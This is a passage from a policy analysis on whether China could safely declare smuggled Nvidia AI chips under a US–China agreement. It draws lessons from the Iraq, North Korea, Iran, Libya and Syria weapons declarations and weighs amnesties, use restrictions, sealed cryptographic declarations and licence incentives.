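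Iraq's leaders didn't fully control what Iraq disclosed. They had trouble getting subordinates to carry out orders, which made it even harder to decide how much to reveal (Braut-Hegghammer 2020, *Cheater's Dilemma*). Beijing would have a similar problem with companies that own smuggled chips.

### The fight over supplier names

UN inspectors decided early on not to publish the names of Iraq's suppliers. Rolf Ekeus, the first head of UNSCOM, planned to give the Security Council a classified list and to tell each government only about its own companies, and only if it asked, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Iraq's Nuclear Suppliers May Never Be Named*. A government that feared embarrassment could choose not to ask. Inspectors kept the names secret because they needed suppliers to keep giving them information. Hans Blix, who later headed UNMOVIC, gave the same reason in December 2002,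 saying that if inspectors published the names, "they would never get another foreign supplier to give them any information".

Even with this protection, some governments refused to help. In early 1999, UNSCOM was still waiting for several of them to answer its questions, and it needed those answers to check Iraq's declared purchases.

The suppliers' names became a diplomatic problem when Iraq filed its last major declaration, of nearly 12,000 pages, on 7 December 2002. American officials collected the Security Council's copy the next day and took it to Washington, despite an earlier agreement to give all 15 members copies at the same time. Norway objected to becoming a "second-class country", according to MEED's *Ignoring UN protests, US takes control of Iraqi dossier*. The official reason for limiting access was that the declaration contained instructions for making weapons. A UN official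 quoted in The Irish Times' *Dossier on Iraqi arms names Western suppliers* suggested that the big powers might also be nervous about the names.

The Pakistani newspaper *Dawn* reported that the ten elected members eventually got about 3,500 pages on chemical and biological weapons and missiles, with the names of foreign companies and individuals blacked out, apparently in a hurry. But that same week the Berlin newspaper *Die Tageszeitung* published names from a full copy, including those of more than 80 German companies and 24 American ones. When a member of Parliament asked the British government to publish the British names, a minister replied that it would be premature to comment, according to Hansard (2002).

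There were fair arguments for keeping suppliers' names secret. Ewen Buchanan, a spokesman for the inspectors, asked whether a company should be held responsible if it thought it was selling a fermenter to a brewery. Some diplomats also suspected that Iraq had named famous companies deliberately to embarrass their governments, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iraq List Censored to Protect the Innocent and the Helpful*. Beijing could try the same, since a declaration tracing tens of thousands of smuggled chips to Supermicro servers and Samsung memory would also be awkward for Washington and Seoul.

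Few suppliers went to prison. The best-known exception is Frans van Anraat, a Dutch trader who sold Iraq an ingredient of mustard gas. A Dutch court sentenced him to 15 years in 2005, but American customs investigators had been pursuing him since the 1980s and hadn't needed an Iraqi declaration to identify him. UNMOVIC's *Iraq’s Procurement Activities*, a history published after the war, still does not name the supplier countries, companies or people.

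This precedent is only mildly reassuring for Beijing. Governments kept suppliers' names secret to protect their own companies and the inspectors' sources, not Iraq. People who smuggle Nvidia chips have broken American law, and the US government wants their names.

### North Korea's plutonium report

North Korea's May 1992 declaration concerned hidden output more than suppliers. The country had recently accepted inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and had to list all its nuclear material. It declared about 90 grams of plutonium, far too little for a bomb, and said it had extracted all of it from damaged fuel rods in one operation in 1990.

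Inspectors took samples at the plant and had them dated. Plutonium-241 decays into americium with a half-life of about 14 years. Extraction removes the americium, so the amount that has built up since then shows when the plutonium was extracted. About 5 percent of the plutonium-241 will have become americium after one year, and about 14 percent after three. If North Korea had carried out only one extraction, all the samples should have given the same date. Instead, they indicated at least three extractions, in different years. The plutonium also did not match the waste that was supposed to have come from the same operation.

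The results showed that North Korea's account was false, but not how much plutonium it had. American satellite images then revealed two sites that seemed to hold undeclared waste. In February 1993 the IAEA demanded to inspect them, and in March North Korea announced it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. By June 1994 the United States was considering air strikes.

In the end, North Korea suffered little for lying. Under an agreement of October 1994, it froze its reactor in return for fuel oil and the promise of two new power reactors. It could delay a full account of its past until work on the first new reactor was well under way, and the agreement collapsed in 2002, before work had got that far. Other governments could reasonably have concluded that a false declaration was a tolerable risk for a state that still had something to bargain with.

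North Korea tried again in 2008, giving American officials about 18,000 pages of reactor records to support a new plutonium figure. According to press reports, the pages had traces of highly enriched uranium on them, which North Korea had denied producing. A chip's date of manufacture could similarly reveal what its owner is hiding.

### Two customers of the Khan network

Iran and Libya bought much of their uranium-enrichment technology from a network run by the Pakistani metallurgist A. Q. Khan. Both began to disclose their purchases in late 2003.

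In February 2003 Iran told the IAEA that it had developed its centrifuges (the machines that enrich uranium) by itself from public sources. That summer inspectors found particles of highly enriched uranium at two sites. Iran maintained that it had never enriched uranium beyond 1.2 percent, so the only innocent explanation was that the particles had arrived on second-hand foreign parts. To defend itself against the more serious charge of making highly enriched uranium, Iran had to admit that it had a foreign supplier. In October it gave inspectors a list of its imported parts and identified the batches that it blamed for the contamination, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2003).

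Beijing could face a similar choice if it declared more Ascend chips than SMIC could plausibly have made.

In a letter of 21 October 2003, Iran promised "full transparency" and asked the IAEA to take account of its fear that disclosure would lead to more sanctions. Iran admitted in the letter to secret experiments with plutonium and lasers but left out the P-2, a more advanced centrifuge whose designs it had also obtained from Khan's network. After inspectors found out that the network had sold the P-2 to Libya, they questioned Iran, which admitted early in 2004 that it had the designs. Iranian documents that Israel stole in 2018 show that Iran had also secretly continued parts of its nuclear weapons research.

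The IAEA's governing board criticised Iran in November 2003 but did not refer it to the Security Council until February 2006, after Iran had resumed enrichment. The Council imposed sanctions that December. Iran's representative complained that the more Iran cooperated, the harsher the response became. That complaint is only partly fair, since Iran had also withheld information and restarted the work that worried other governments. Pauly concedes that Iran's partial concessions of 2003 don't fit the assurance dilemma very well, because Washington had offered no reassurance. Iran seems to have made them because it feared being invaded next, which suggests that threats can produce a partial declaration but not necessarily a complete one.

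Libya disclosed much more. It had paid Khan between $100 million and $200 million for a complete enrichment plant. For months its negotiators denied having a weapons programme, because Muammar Qaddafi suspected that the United States would use a confession as an excuse to attack. American and British intelligence officers overcame these denials by presenting their evidence in private. In October 2003 they intercepted centrifuge parts on a ship called the *BBC China* and told Libya but not the press. In November they played a recording of Khan discussing the plant with the head of Libya's programme. Qaddafi's son later recalled that this discretion had reassured his father. Libya announced on 19 December that it would give up its programmes.

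Libya disclosed designs for a nuclear weapon and information about suppliers in several countries. The IAEA gave the Swiss government the names of two companies and 15 Swiss nationals, according to *Libya Refined a Small Amount of Plutonium in Nuclear Program*, a news report carried by Islamweb. The agency was therefore willing to name suppliers to a government that could prosecute them. Libya also reported a shipment of centrifuge parts in March 2004 that Western intelligence had missed, as Business Recorder noted.

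Libya's declaration was only partly responsible for exposing Khan's network, because Western intelligence had already penetrated it. Khan confessed on television in February 2004. Pakistan's president pardoned him the next day and put him under house arrest. Three Swiss engineers from one family were sentenced in 2012 to prison terms they had already served. They had also worked for the CIA, and the Swiss government had destroyed much of the evidence, so it seems that intelligence agencies sometimes have their own reasons to keep a supplier out of court.

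Libya benefited from its honesty for several years. Diplomats expected the IAEA to report Libya's violations without asking for sanctions, because Libya had admitted them (Dawn's *Libya produced plutonium* (2004)). By mid-2006 the United States had lifted most of its own sanctions and restored full diplomatic relations. Bush and Blair wanted other states to see that disarming brought rewards. Libya's better treatment compared with Iran was not purely a reward for candour, though, because Libya was also giving up its whole programme while Iran wanted to keep enriching uranium.

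In 2011 the United States and its allies, including Britain, intervened in Libya's civil war, and rebels killed Qaddafi that October. Britain had signed a letter in 2006 promising not to use force against Libya. Pauly found that Obama's senior advisers hardly discussed what other governments would learn from the intervention about disarmament deals. North Korea's foreign ministry soon described the earlier bargain as a trick to disarm Libya, though no one attacked Libya because of what it had declared. The main worry for Beijing is how easily a later American administration forgot what an earlier one had promised.

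Libya's declaration was also incomplete. After Qaddafi fell, the new government reported chemical weapons he had hidden, including artillery shells filled with mustard agent.

### Syria and the quieter chemical declarations

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in September 2013 to avoid American air strikes, after a sarin attack killed hundreds of people near Damascus. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, which other countries helped to remove and destroy. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) soon found gaps in the declaration. Over the next decade Syria amended it at least 17 times, adding a ricin plant and several research sites, mostly in response to questions or laboratory results. Late in 2024, 19 of the 26 problems the inspectors had raised were still unresolved.

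Syria's declared chemicals later helped to incriminate it. UN and OPCW investigators compared impurities in sarin from an April 2017 attack on the town of Khan Shaykhun with those in the ingredient that Syria had surrendered. The impurities matched, which was strong evidence that the government had kept some of its old stock. Investigators can therefore use the accurate parts of a declaration as a reference for detecting lies elsewhere.

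Syria's foreign suppliers faced few consequences. William Hague, the British foreign secretary, told Parliament in July 2014 that Syria had probably used British exports from the 1980s to make nerve agents. German newspapers reported that the OPCW had given the German government a list of German suppliers and that the government had classified it.

The gradual amendments gave Syria time. It avoided the strikes threatened in 2013, although the United States bombed it in 2017 and 2018 after further chemical attacks, and Syria lost its voting rights at the OPCW in 2021. After President Assad fell in December 2024, the OPCW said there might be more than 100 chemical weapons sites, several times the number his government had declared.

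Some declarations under the same convention were more honest. India had stated in 1992 that it possessed no chemical weapons, but in 1997 it declared more than 1,000 tonnes. It destroyed them under inspection and faced no sanctions. In 2003 Albania declared about 16 tonnes, stored in containers with Chinese markings, and the United States paid to destroy them. China had presumably supplied them in the 1970s, when it was Albania's ally, and it faced no penalty. These cases support the view that the danger of declaring is overstated. But they are a poor guide to declaring chips that Chinese companies still need, because both stocks were old and neither country wanted to keep them.

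### China's subsidy notifications

Like all members of the World Trade Organization (WTO), China must already report regularly on subsidies that favour particular companies or industries, even though other governments might punish it for them. Under Article 25.7 of the WTO's subsidies agreement, reporting a subsidy does not prejudge its legal status, so a government that reports one isn't admitting that it broke the rules.

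Under Article 25.7 of the WTO's subsidies agreement, notifying a subsidy does not settle whether it is legal, but other governments can still use the notification to find subsidies to challenge. China filed its first notification in April 2006, more than four years after joining the WTO, and listed over 70 programmes. American officials thought several of them were illegal and asked China to withdraw them. When China refused to do so immediately, the United States opened a formal dispute in February 2007, and by the end of the year China had agreed to scrap the disputed subsidies. American companies seeking duties on Chinese goods also cite China's notifications as evidence that a subsidy exists.

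Beijing therefore had reason to fear that what it disclosed would be used against it, and its notifications remained incomplete. The first ones left out all provincial and local subsidies, which China began to report only in 2016. In 2011 the United States submitted a list of nearly 200 Chinese programmes under a rule that lets one member report another's subsidies.

Fear of retaliation can't be the whole explanation, because countries with little to hide also fail to report. Several months after the 2023 deadline, about half of the WTO's members had not filed that year's subsidy notification. Many were poor countries that can barely afford subsidies and have few trade officials. Governments also face few consequences for not filing. Even a rich government may struggle to collect figures from hundreds of cities and agencies that have no interest in supplying them. Governments also disagree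 about what counts as a subsidy. Chinese officials have described the national fund that invests in chipmakers as a commercial investor, while US officials consider its money a subsidy. And if half the members don't report, the others have less reason to report carefully.

Each of these problems could recur with chips, and a promise not to punish anyone would not solve them. For instance, Beijing might see little point in preparing a careful declaration if other countries filed theirs late.

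### How the cases compare

| Case | What the declaration exposed | What happened to the declarant | What happened to the suppliers | Did honesty pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq, 1991–2002 | Suppliers unknown to inspectors; illegal engine imports | Sanctions continued, then invasion | Inspectors withheld most names; newspapers published some | No |
| North Korea, 1992 | More plutonium extraction than it had declared | A crisis, then fuel oil and promised reactors | Not at issue | Untested, because it lied |
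| Iran, 2003 | Foreign centrifuge parts | A delay of about three years, then UN sanctions | Khan confessed; Pakistan pardoned him | Briefly, for partial honesty |
| Libya, 2003–04 | Most of its dealings with Khan's network | Sanctions lifted; leader overthrown in 2011 | A few arrests and short sentences | Yes, for several years |
| Syria, from 2013 | Chemical stocks and, slowly, further sites | Avoided strikes in 2013 but not later | Little; governments kept some names secret | Unclear |
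| China at the WTO, from 2006 | Subsidies that Washington considered illegal | A trade dispute, then withdrawal of the subsidies | Not at issue | Not much |

These cases are too few to support a general rule, and they aren't a fair sample. Historians write about declarations that led to a crisis rather than the hundreds of accurate ones filed with the IAEA and the OPCW. The weapons cases also involve states that were weak or under heavy pressure. Nobody could threaten China with invasion to make it declare its chips, and it can retaliate with controls on rare earths. China is therefore better able than those states to refuse to make a declaration, and to punish the United States for misusing one.

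China's legal position also differs from that of Iraq and Syria, which were declaring things that the Security Council or a treaty had forbidden. China has no treaty duty to declare AI chips and has never accepted the American rules that its companies are accused of breaking, so an admission would be less shameful for Beijing. But no international body can lift American export controls, whereas an inspection agency could in principle have removed the legal basis for sanctions on Iraq by certifying that it had disarmed.

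The export controls are also meant to limit China's computing power, whether or not its companies admit to smuggling. This puts China uncomfortably close to Iraq's position after 1997, when the United States had made it fairly clear that sanctions would stay regardless of what inspectors found.

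## Proposals to shield declared information from enforcement

No published draft of an AI agreement seems to include an amnesty for smuggled chips, so negotiators who wanted one would have to adapt it from tax or export-control law. They could also limit how governments use a declaration, let China leave out or seal some details, pay owners to hand over their chips, or offer new chip licences in return. Together these measures would probably protect the Chinese owners fairly well, but they would do less to protect brokers and supply routes. Most of the measures also depend on promises that a later president or Congress could break.

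### An amnesty with a cut-off date

Under an amnesty, the United States would promise not to punish the owners of smuggled chips that met a cut-off date, provided China declared the chips by a deadline. Owners would avoid fines, criminal charges and placement on the Entity List, but American officials would still learn how many chips smugglers had brought into China.

US agencies already treat companies more leniently if they report their own export violations. BIS's guidelines roughly halve the starting penalty in such cases. The Justice Department's National Security Division presumes it will not prosecute a company that promptly reports a possible crime, cooperates and fixes the problem, unless there are aggravating factors such as the involvement of senior managers.

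These rules would help few owners of smuggled chips. BIS gives credit only if the report arrives before the government has learned of the violation from another source and started investigating. Cooperation usually means naming the people involved, and the Justice Department's policy protects companies but not their staff. Even after an owner reports a violation, General Prohibition 10 would bar them from using the chip without BIS's permission, so an amnesty would have to give that permission to all the owners at once.

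American tax law offers a closer model. From 2009 to 2018 the Internal Revenue Service ran programmes for Americans with undeclared foreign bank accounts. Participants paid the tax they owed, plus interest and a penalty, and generally avoided prosecution. More than 56,000 people took part and paid $11.1 billion. Many came forward after the Swiss bank UBS agreed to hand over thousands of customers' names, which made getting caught more likely. Participants also had to identify their banks and advisers, and the government used this information to pursue those banks and advisers. A similar amnesty for chips would protect owners while making brokers easier to catch.

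Critics would object that an amnesty rewards smuggling and encourages more of it. A company that had obeyed the controls would see its competitors keep their smuggled Blackwells. Buyers who expected an amnesty would rush to import chips before the cut-off date. For example, if a smuggled server is worth $500,000 to a Chinese company and costs $400,000, and the company expects to lose $150,000 on average from later sanctions, it would lose $50,000 on average by buying. If it thinks there is an even chance of an amnesty, its expected loss from sanctions falls to $75,000, and it would gain $25,000 on average by buying.

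The usual proposal for keeping an amnesty from encouraging more smuggling is to set the cut-off date before the amnesty is announced. Governments could also base the cut-off on when a chip was made, which is harder to falsify than when it arrived. Smugglers could still bring in old chips from stocks abroad, but those stocks would shrink. Neither measure would stop companies from smuggling in the hope of a second amnesty, but a second amnesty might not be needed. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that if an agreement tracks all new chips successfully, inspectors need to look for hidden ones only when the agreement begins.

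### 100,000 smuggled B200s

Suppose that in June 2027 the two governments announce an amnesty for chips made before July 2026, and China declares 100,000 B200s. These have the computing power of about 250,000 H100s and would fill 12,500 servers, which cost $3.75 billion at $300,000 each. One cloud company holds 60,000 of the chips and smaller companies hold the rest. Inspectors find that 5,000 of the cloud company's chips were made after the cut-off date.

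| | What the amnesty would change | What would remain |
|---|---|---|
| The chips | 95,000 could stay in use with BIS's permission, and inspectors would tag them | The other 5,000 would still be unlawful, and Nvidia might refuse to service any of them |
| The Chinese holders | No fines, charges or Entity List for the 95,000; banks and software suppliers could deal with the owners | The cloud company could face penalties for the 5,000 |
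| The foreign broker | Nothing, unless the amnesty also covered sellers | Prosecution in the United States or under another country's laws |
| The US investigation | Prosecutors could not use the declaration against the owners | They could continue with evidence they already had, and would know how large the trade was |

If BIS already had evidence that a Malaysian company had diverted 40,000 of the chips, it could continue that case. It would also learn from the declaration that it had missed the other 60,000 B200s, more than half of the total. Even if prosecutors could not use the declaration to trace them, officials would look harder for other routes and might ask the Malaysian government to inspect more warehouses.

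The hardest decision would be whether to cover brokers, because an amnesty limited to Chinese owners would leave brokers exposed to enforcement. Some might argue that their first purchase was lawful. According to Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026), Chinese-owned companies abroad may have been able to buy Blackwells without a licence for about 18 months, though Trump administration officials disputed whether this loophole existed. Even if it did, sending the chips on to China would have broken the rules.

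Excluding brokers from the amnesty would not hurt Beijing much if it meant to comply. An agreement that tracked new chips would close the smuggling routes anyway, and the amnesty would still cover the brokers' past customers. Beijing would lose a lot only if it planned to keep using the same brokers, so an American negotiator could reasonably refuse to protect them. Beijing's reaction might indicate whether it had such plans.

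### Limits on how governments use the declaration

A use restriction is a promise that declared information will be used only to verify the agreement. Unlike an amnesty, it would still let the United States punish smugglers it caught by other means. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, which would send the whole register to Washington, has no such restriction. They do quote a rule in the IAEA's statute that forbids agency staff to reveal industrial secrets or other confidential information they learn through their work. But that rule is subject to the staff's duties to the agency, and it does not bind the governments on the agency's board.

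The Chemical Weapons Convention is stricter. Article VII requires each government to treat information it receives in confidence from the inspectorate as confidential, and to use it only in connection with its rights and obligations under the convention. If a chip agreement copied Article VII, BIS would violate the agreement if it used the register to put a company on the Entity List. However, the American law that implements the convention allows federal agencies to share companies' confidential information to enforce other laws. Congress would have to leave that exception out of the law implementing a chip agreement.

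Officials could also secretly break a use restriction, for instance by finding a Malaysian company through the register and then claiming that a customs record led them to it. American criminal law has a partial remedy for this. When a court forces witnesses to testify under use immunity, prosecutors who later charge them must show that their evidence came from an independent source. A chip agreement could require American prosecutors to show the same in every chip-smuggling case.

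Shielding declared information could ruin good cases. In 1990 an appeals court set aside the convictions of Oliver North, a former White House aide, because witnesses might have been influenced by testimony he had given to Congress under immunity. A broker's lawyers would argue that the register had tainted the investigation in the same way. Prosecutors could reduce this risk by depositing a dated, sealed copy of their evidence with a court before the declaration arrived, as they did before North testified.

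This would not protect companies from the Entity List, because American courts have little power to review BIS's listing decisions. Someone independent would have to check that BIS had enough evidence before it saw the register. The US government would probably accept a retired American judge more readily than an international panel, but Beijing might not trust the judge.

Beijing would be even safer from enforcement if Washington never saw the register. Baker and colleagues consider declarations of who owns chips less sensitive than declarations of how the chips are used. In explaining why, they discuss the risk that an enemy might use the list to choose military targets, not the risk of sanctions. They add that the technology they propose for protecting AI models could also protect ownership data.

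### Missing chips and sales records

China could also declare its chips without saying where they came from. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) describes a similar arrangement, in which states would report chips' locations and identifiers but not their purchase histories. This would protect brokers only partly, because investigators could still trace serial numbers to the first buyer, and the B200s would still have no lawful origin. China could hide that only by also omitting the chip models, which would leave inspectors able to check very little.

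The sales records that would help verifiers find undeclared chips also show who sold the smuggled ones. This conflict is real but narrower than it looks, because verifiers can check whether chips are missing without knowing how anyone bought them. For each model, they need only this sum:

Missing chips = chips made − chips declared in all countries − chips certified as destroyed

If Nvidia had made 5 million B200s, all countries together had declared 4.7 million, and inspectors had certified the destruction of 100,000, then 200,000 would be missing. Verifiers could calculate this without sales records. They would need those records only if the number was worryingly large, and then only for the missing chips.

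They would still have to make sure that no serial number was false or appeared twice, ideally without showing China's list to American officials. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, proposes a data centre that both sides have inspected and that can run calculations on private data. Nvidia could enter the serial numbers of the chips it had made, and each government could enter those it was declaring. The data centre would report only how many of Nvidia's chips no government had declared. If it also listed their serial numbers, American officials could reconstruct China's register by taking Nvidia's production list and removing the undeclared chips and those that other countries had declared to them.

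A bare number has an obvious weakness, which is that it doesn't tell inspectors where to look. The missing B200s could be in a Shenzhen warehouse, a data centre in a country outside the agreement or a scrapyard in Texas. Scher and colleagues suggest that international inspectors could check limited samples of sales data rather than complete records. If 5 percent of the chips sold were hidden, a random sample of 60 would have about a 95 percent chance of including at least one of them:

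1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.95

A larger sample would show roughly how many chips were missing and where they were last seen. It would still expose the sellers it included, so the agreement would have to restrict the use of those records too. But most brokers would escape notice, while a government hiding tens of thousands of chips would run a serious risk of getting caught.

The conflict is harder to avoid in Chinese factories. Inspectors could count finished Ascends at the factory gate without learning SMIC's yield. But if they counted only finished chips, a factory manager could record good dies as defective and send them to a secret packaging plant. To rule this out, inspectors would have to count the defective dies and watch them being destroyed. Anyone who knew both counts could work out the yield. The agreement could keep the count of defective dies from governments, but the inspectors would still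 know it.

### Opening the declaration in stages

Scher and colleagues propose registering the largest clusters first. This would reduce China's initial risk if it could see how the United States treated the first owners before naming the others, but the proposed timetable is too fast for that. The cloud company's 60,000 B200s would have to be registered on the first day if they were in large clusters, while a smaller company with 800 B200s in one cluster, equivalent to about 2,000 H100s, would have ten days. BIS would have had little time to review the first register by then. A slower timetable would give China more time to judge US behaviour, but it would also give owners time to split large clusters and move the chips.

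A sealed declaration would solve that problem by fixing the contents at the start. *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification* (Philippe, Glaser and Felten, 2018) describes one designed for North Korea, which feared that a full list of its nuclear sites would give the United States a list of targets. The method relies on a hash function, which turns a text of any length into a short string of characters. No one can feasibly recover the text from the string or find another text that gives the same string. China could publish the string on the first day and reveal the text years later, and anyone could then check that the text had not changed.

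The declaring state adds a secret random number to each entry before hashing it. Otherwise, an American analyst could guess an entry, such as "3,000 H100s" at a known address, hash the guess and check whether it matched the declared hash.

Philippe and colleagues arrange the entries in a tree so that the state can reveal its declaration one site at a time. They divide the map into a grid and give every point an entry, even if it only records that nothing is there. They then hash the entries in pairs, hash the results in pairs, and repeat until one hash remains, which the state publishes. At a spacing of about a mile, North Korea would need 151,200 points and a rectangle around mainland China would need about eight million, but China's tree would have only 23 levels. To prove what it had declared at one point, China would have to reveal that entry and 23 hashes, which would disclose nothing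 about other sites.

The same design lets US officials check for undeclared sites. If American intelligence suspected that a warehouse in Shenzhen held AI chips, US officials would give China its coordinates, and China would have to open the entry for that location. If the entry listed the chips, inspectors could check them later. If it was empty, inspectors would have to visit soon. A false entry would be dangerous for China because China could not alter it afterwards.

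China could also open each entry in stages, starting with the number of chips and keeping their models and serial numbers sealed until a dispute required them. Even a delay would help brokers. If China opened the serial numbers after six years, the usual five-year limit for federal charges would have passed for most of the old sales, although the limit would not protect a broker who had fled from American justice.

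American officials might abuse the system by challenging hundreds of addresses to find out which had chips, so an agreement would need to limit the number of challenges. They would also object that sealed entries can't prove that China is within a national limit on computing power. Other cryptographic methods could address this by showing that the hidden numbers add up to a published total, but they can't show that the numbers are true, so inspectors would still have to visit some sites. Philippe and colleagues would prefer to choose the sites at random but expect North Korea to want to start with sites that are already known or less sensitive. China would probably want to do the same.

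### Buying the chips or offering licences

Scher and colleagues suggest that a government could pay owners to bring their chips into monitored data centres, either by buying the chips or by letting the owners keep them and subsidising their electricity. It could also buy broken chips at a lower price and certify their destruction, so that nobody could repair them for use elsewhere. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes similar incentives, such as tax breaks for universities and start-ups that move their chips into large data centres. Scher and colleagues consider compensation most useful for finding small clusters within a country, but only somewhat useful for convincing other countries that the search was complete.

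A buy-back could hide who had owned the chips. If Beijing bought the 40,000 B200s held by smaller companies, it could move them to a few state data centres and declare them as its own, so the register would not name the companies. The purchase would cost about $1.5 billion at $300,000 a server, which Beijing could afford. Investigators could still use the serial numbers to trace the brokers, unless Beijing was allowed to replace those numbers with new tags.

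The objection is that paying for declared chips rewards people for smuggling and could finance further purchases. Beijing could limit both effects by paying less than the chips cost and excluding chips made after the cut-off date. But if it offered too little, owners would keep their chips hidden, particularly while chips were scarce.

Licences could also reward China for declaring smuggled chips. The Secure Chips Agreement in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) would restrict non-participating countries' access to the most advanced chips. A US–China version might license one H200 for every smuggled chip that China declared and put under monitoring. This would compensate China for the exposure but would not reduce it.

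Chinese companies would probably like this offer of licences more than Beijing would. *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026) reports that Washington approved exports of 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026, including 150,000 for Tencent. The companies had asked for 3.4 million. But according to *Andrew Lohn Testimony* (Lohn, 2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told senators in April that China had not bought any of the newly permitted chips. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026) cites reports that Beijing approved some imports only if the buyer also bought Chinese chips. A licence is therefore worth little unless Beijing lets the company use it. If Beijing did, the offer might at least persuade companies to tell it about their smuggled chips. Beijing itself might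 prefer permission to buy high-bandwidth memory, which it asked for in the 2025 trade talks.

American critics would say that the government was selling its security policy. Oelofse, writing for the German broadcaster DW, quotes a critic of the August 2025 deal on H20 chips who argued roughly that the United States shouldn't sell the chip if it is a security risk, and has no reason to charge extra if it isn't. A supporter could reply that monitoring changes the risk, because a chip that inspectors can check is less dangerous than one in an unknown warehouse. This argument supports licences under an agreement better than it supports the existing ones. Tang and Tran point out that H200 buyers must already identify their remote users and restrict resale, but that American officials would find it very hard to check compliance inside China.

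### Whether Washington could keep its promise

A president could promise most of these protections but could make only some of them permanent.

| Form of promise | What it could protect | Who could undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Presidential pardon | People and companies, from punishment for past federal crimes | Nobody, once the president has granted it |
| BIS authorisation | Continued use of the chips, and companies that service or finance them | A later BIS |
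| Executive agreement | Owners, from new penalties or Entity List decisions | A later president |
| Treaty or law passed by Congress | All of these | Congress, by passing a new law |

A presidential pardon can cover a whole group, as when Jimmy Carter pardoned Vietnam draft evaders in 1977, but it covers only past crimes. Running a smuggled B200 is arguably a new violation each day, so the owner would also need a BIS authorisation, which the next administration could cancel. A pardon also would not keep a company off the Entity List, because being listed is not a criminal punishment.

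Federal prosecutors work for the president, who could tell the attorney general not to bring certain cases, but the next president could reverse the instruction. Someone who gave evidence in return for a signed non-prosecution agreement could ask a court to enforce that agreement. A Chinese company that relied on a general promise to Beijing would have a weaker claim.

Only Congress could provide broad legal protection, either by passing a law or through a treaty that two thirds of the Senate approved. A later Congress could still repeal the law, and American courts would apply a new law even if it broke the treaty. In 1942, for example, Congress suspended the confidentiality of census records because of the war, and the Census Bureau then gave the Treasury Department the names and addresses of people of Japanese ancestry in the Washington area. However, the Constitution prevents Congress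 from reviving a criminal case after the time limit for prosecution has expired, which is another argument for keeping a declaration sealed for several years.

A recent disclosure would not reassure Beijing that declared information would stay confidential. On 19 November 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee published the approval figures for Tencent and others, which Deccan Chronicle calls an unusual release of licensing data. Export-control law allows a congressional committee to publish confidential licensing information if the full committee decides that secrecy is against the national interest. If a chip register went to Congress under the same rule, one committee could publish the name of every declared owner.

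The administration has also been divided. According to *US Tightens Advanced AI Chip Export Restrictions On China* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent challenged Lutnick in a Situation Room meeting that month. *U.S. to Clamp Down On AI Chip Loophole Ahead Of Trump Meeting* (Wang, 2026) reports that the new rule on data centres gives Lutnick wide discretion over which buyers face extra safeguards. Chinese negotiators might therefore get a sincere promise from one department that another has the power to ignore. Discussing the H20 deal with Fortune (2025), the political scientist Jennifer Lind complained more broadly that "political whim and personalist politics" were deciding which exports the government allowed.

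Beijing would need its own ways to penalize a broken promise. The draft by Scher and colleagues lets a country withdraw with 12 months' notice, but the country must first give up or disable its large chip clusters. The United States would lose far more than China under that rule, if anyone could enforce it. Scher and colleagues also mention stronger options, such as switches that would let each country shut down the other's clusters, or moving important computers to third countries that could confiscate them. But a country that withdrew would still have the information it had learned from the register. Sealing and staged disclosure are the best protection against this, because the United States can't misuse information it has not yet seen.

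### Whether controls and agreements can coexist

Some of these protections may be unnecessary if China would accept an agreement while the export controls continued. The Soviet Union agreed with the United States to limit nuclear weapons in 1972, 1987 and 1991, even though Western countries restricted technology exports to the Soviet bloc from 1949 to 1994 through a committee called CoCom. In August 1988, two months after the 1987 treaty banning intermediate-range missiles took effect, Congress punished the Japanese company Toshiba Machine for selling the Soviet Union equipment for making quieter submarine propellers.

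The missile treaty is only a partial precedent, because it did not require Moscow to declare its illegal Japanese machines, whereas a chip register would list the smuggled chips themselves. It still suggests that a government can keep export controls separate from arms-control talks if the declarations don't help it enforce the controls.

In 2026 China and the United States both moved to tighten their controls while they negotiated. In October China proposed to restrict exports of some of its own AI technology, while talks on AI safety and a system for reporting incidents made progress (PBS News, *China says it will curb tech exports, including AI*, 2026). The following month in Shenzhen, Trump and Xi agreed that humans should stay in charge of major military decisions involving AI (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026), while Washington tightened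 its restrictions on Chinese companies. These agreements were easier to reach than a declaration would be because neither required China to reveal its chips.

Avellar's proposed methods for locating exported chips could also support an agreement, but at least one Chinese commentary, Fudan University's *The Trump Administration's New AI Export Review Shift* (2026), is hostile to American checks. It describes General Prohibition 10 as unlimited in place and time, and criticises a draft American rule, later withdrawn, for demanding "one-way transparency" from chip buyers. Requiring both countries to file a declaration would address part of this complaint, but only China's would contain evidence of smuggling.

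China's official position leaves room for an agreement. In September the foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that Beijing was willing to continue the AI dialogue on the basis of "respect, fairness, and reciprocity", according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that the two governments held their first AI dialogue that month as part of their trade consultations. If that arrangement lasts, negotiators could discuss a declaration alongside tariffs and chip licences, which would make it easier to trade concessions. But a dispute over tariffs could also endanger the promised protections.
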